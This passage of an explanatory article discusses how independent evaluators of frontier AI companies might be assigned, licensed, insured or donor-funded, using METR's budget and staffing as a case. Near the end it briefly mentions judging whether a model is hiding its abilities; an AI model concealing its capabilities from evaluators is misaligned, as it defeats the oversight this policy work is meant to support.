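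Under either arrangement, the fund or agency could assign evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, but there are few to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many are specialists, so a random draw might assign biologists to test a model's hacking ability. A draw limited to groups qualified for the job might include only two or three, all with some connection to the company. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the industry during their careers.

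A government could instead concentrate on supervising evaluators and let companies choose among them, as the FRONTIER Act would. Fathom likes the bill because licensed IVOs would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work was inadequate. American financial auditing has worked roughly this way since the Enron scandal. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a public board inspects the auditors' work. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately look at risky audits, so the figure overstates how common the problem is. Still, inspection has found bad work but hasn't stopped it in two decades.

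An overseer of AI evaluators would have more trouble spotting bad work than one in finance, where false accounts often come to light when the money runs out. An IVO that wrongly approved a company's defences against catastrophe might look competent for years, and if the overseer waited for a failure in the field, it could be too late. The overseer could still check whether an IVO had followed its own method, tested the right models and reported what it found. Those checks would catch careless or dishonest evaluators, but not careful ones whose method was wrong.

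AI Frontiers proposes replacing evaluators hired by developers with compulsory liability insurance. Because an insurer would have to pay for disasters, it would have a financial reason to assess the developer accurately. Fire and boiler insurers have long inspected what they insure for this reason.

But an insurer can't lose more than it has promised to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, which averages $500 million a year. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer's average yearly loss is only $10 million. A $20 million precaution that halved the risk would be worth $250 million a year to society but only $5 million to the insurer, which would have no financial reason to insist on it. Koivula and Tlaie, who also see a role for insurers, warn that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because one failure could do damage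 around the world. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms, such as bad medical advice or a hiring tool that discriminates, much better than catastrophes.

### Donations and METR's limits

METR relies on donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative connected with the TED conferences), several large American foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

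When donors fund the evaluator, AI companies have no fee to withhold, but the donors decide what gets examined. METR's supporters fund research on catastrophic risk and loss of control, and nobody has raised comparable sums to recheck sepsis alarms in small hospitals or hiring tools in New York. Donors can also lose interest, and few people would accept bank supervision that depended on annual fundraising.

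Money is not METR's tightest constraint at present. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the most thorough kinds of audit would cost several million dollars per company per year. At $5 million each, auditing all six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $30 million a year. METR raised $71 million in commitments in 2026, which would cover more than two years of these audits if it did nothing else.

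People are scarcer. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, not counting leadership, policy and operations. Sending a team of six, like the one at Anthropic, to each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people. METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took roughly half a year of one person's work and answered one question about one company. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to report on a very large developer's entire approach to catastrophic risk at least twice a year.

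A law that guaranteed evaluators steady work would attract more of them. Accounting and security firms could do the parts of an audit that resemble their current work, such as checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but training people to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities will take longer. Until more people can do this, an agency that assigned evaluators would often have little choice about whom to send, and revoking an evaluator's licence might leave a company with nobody to examine it.
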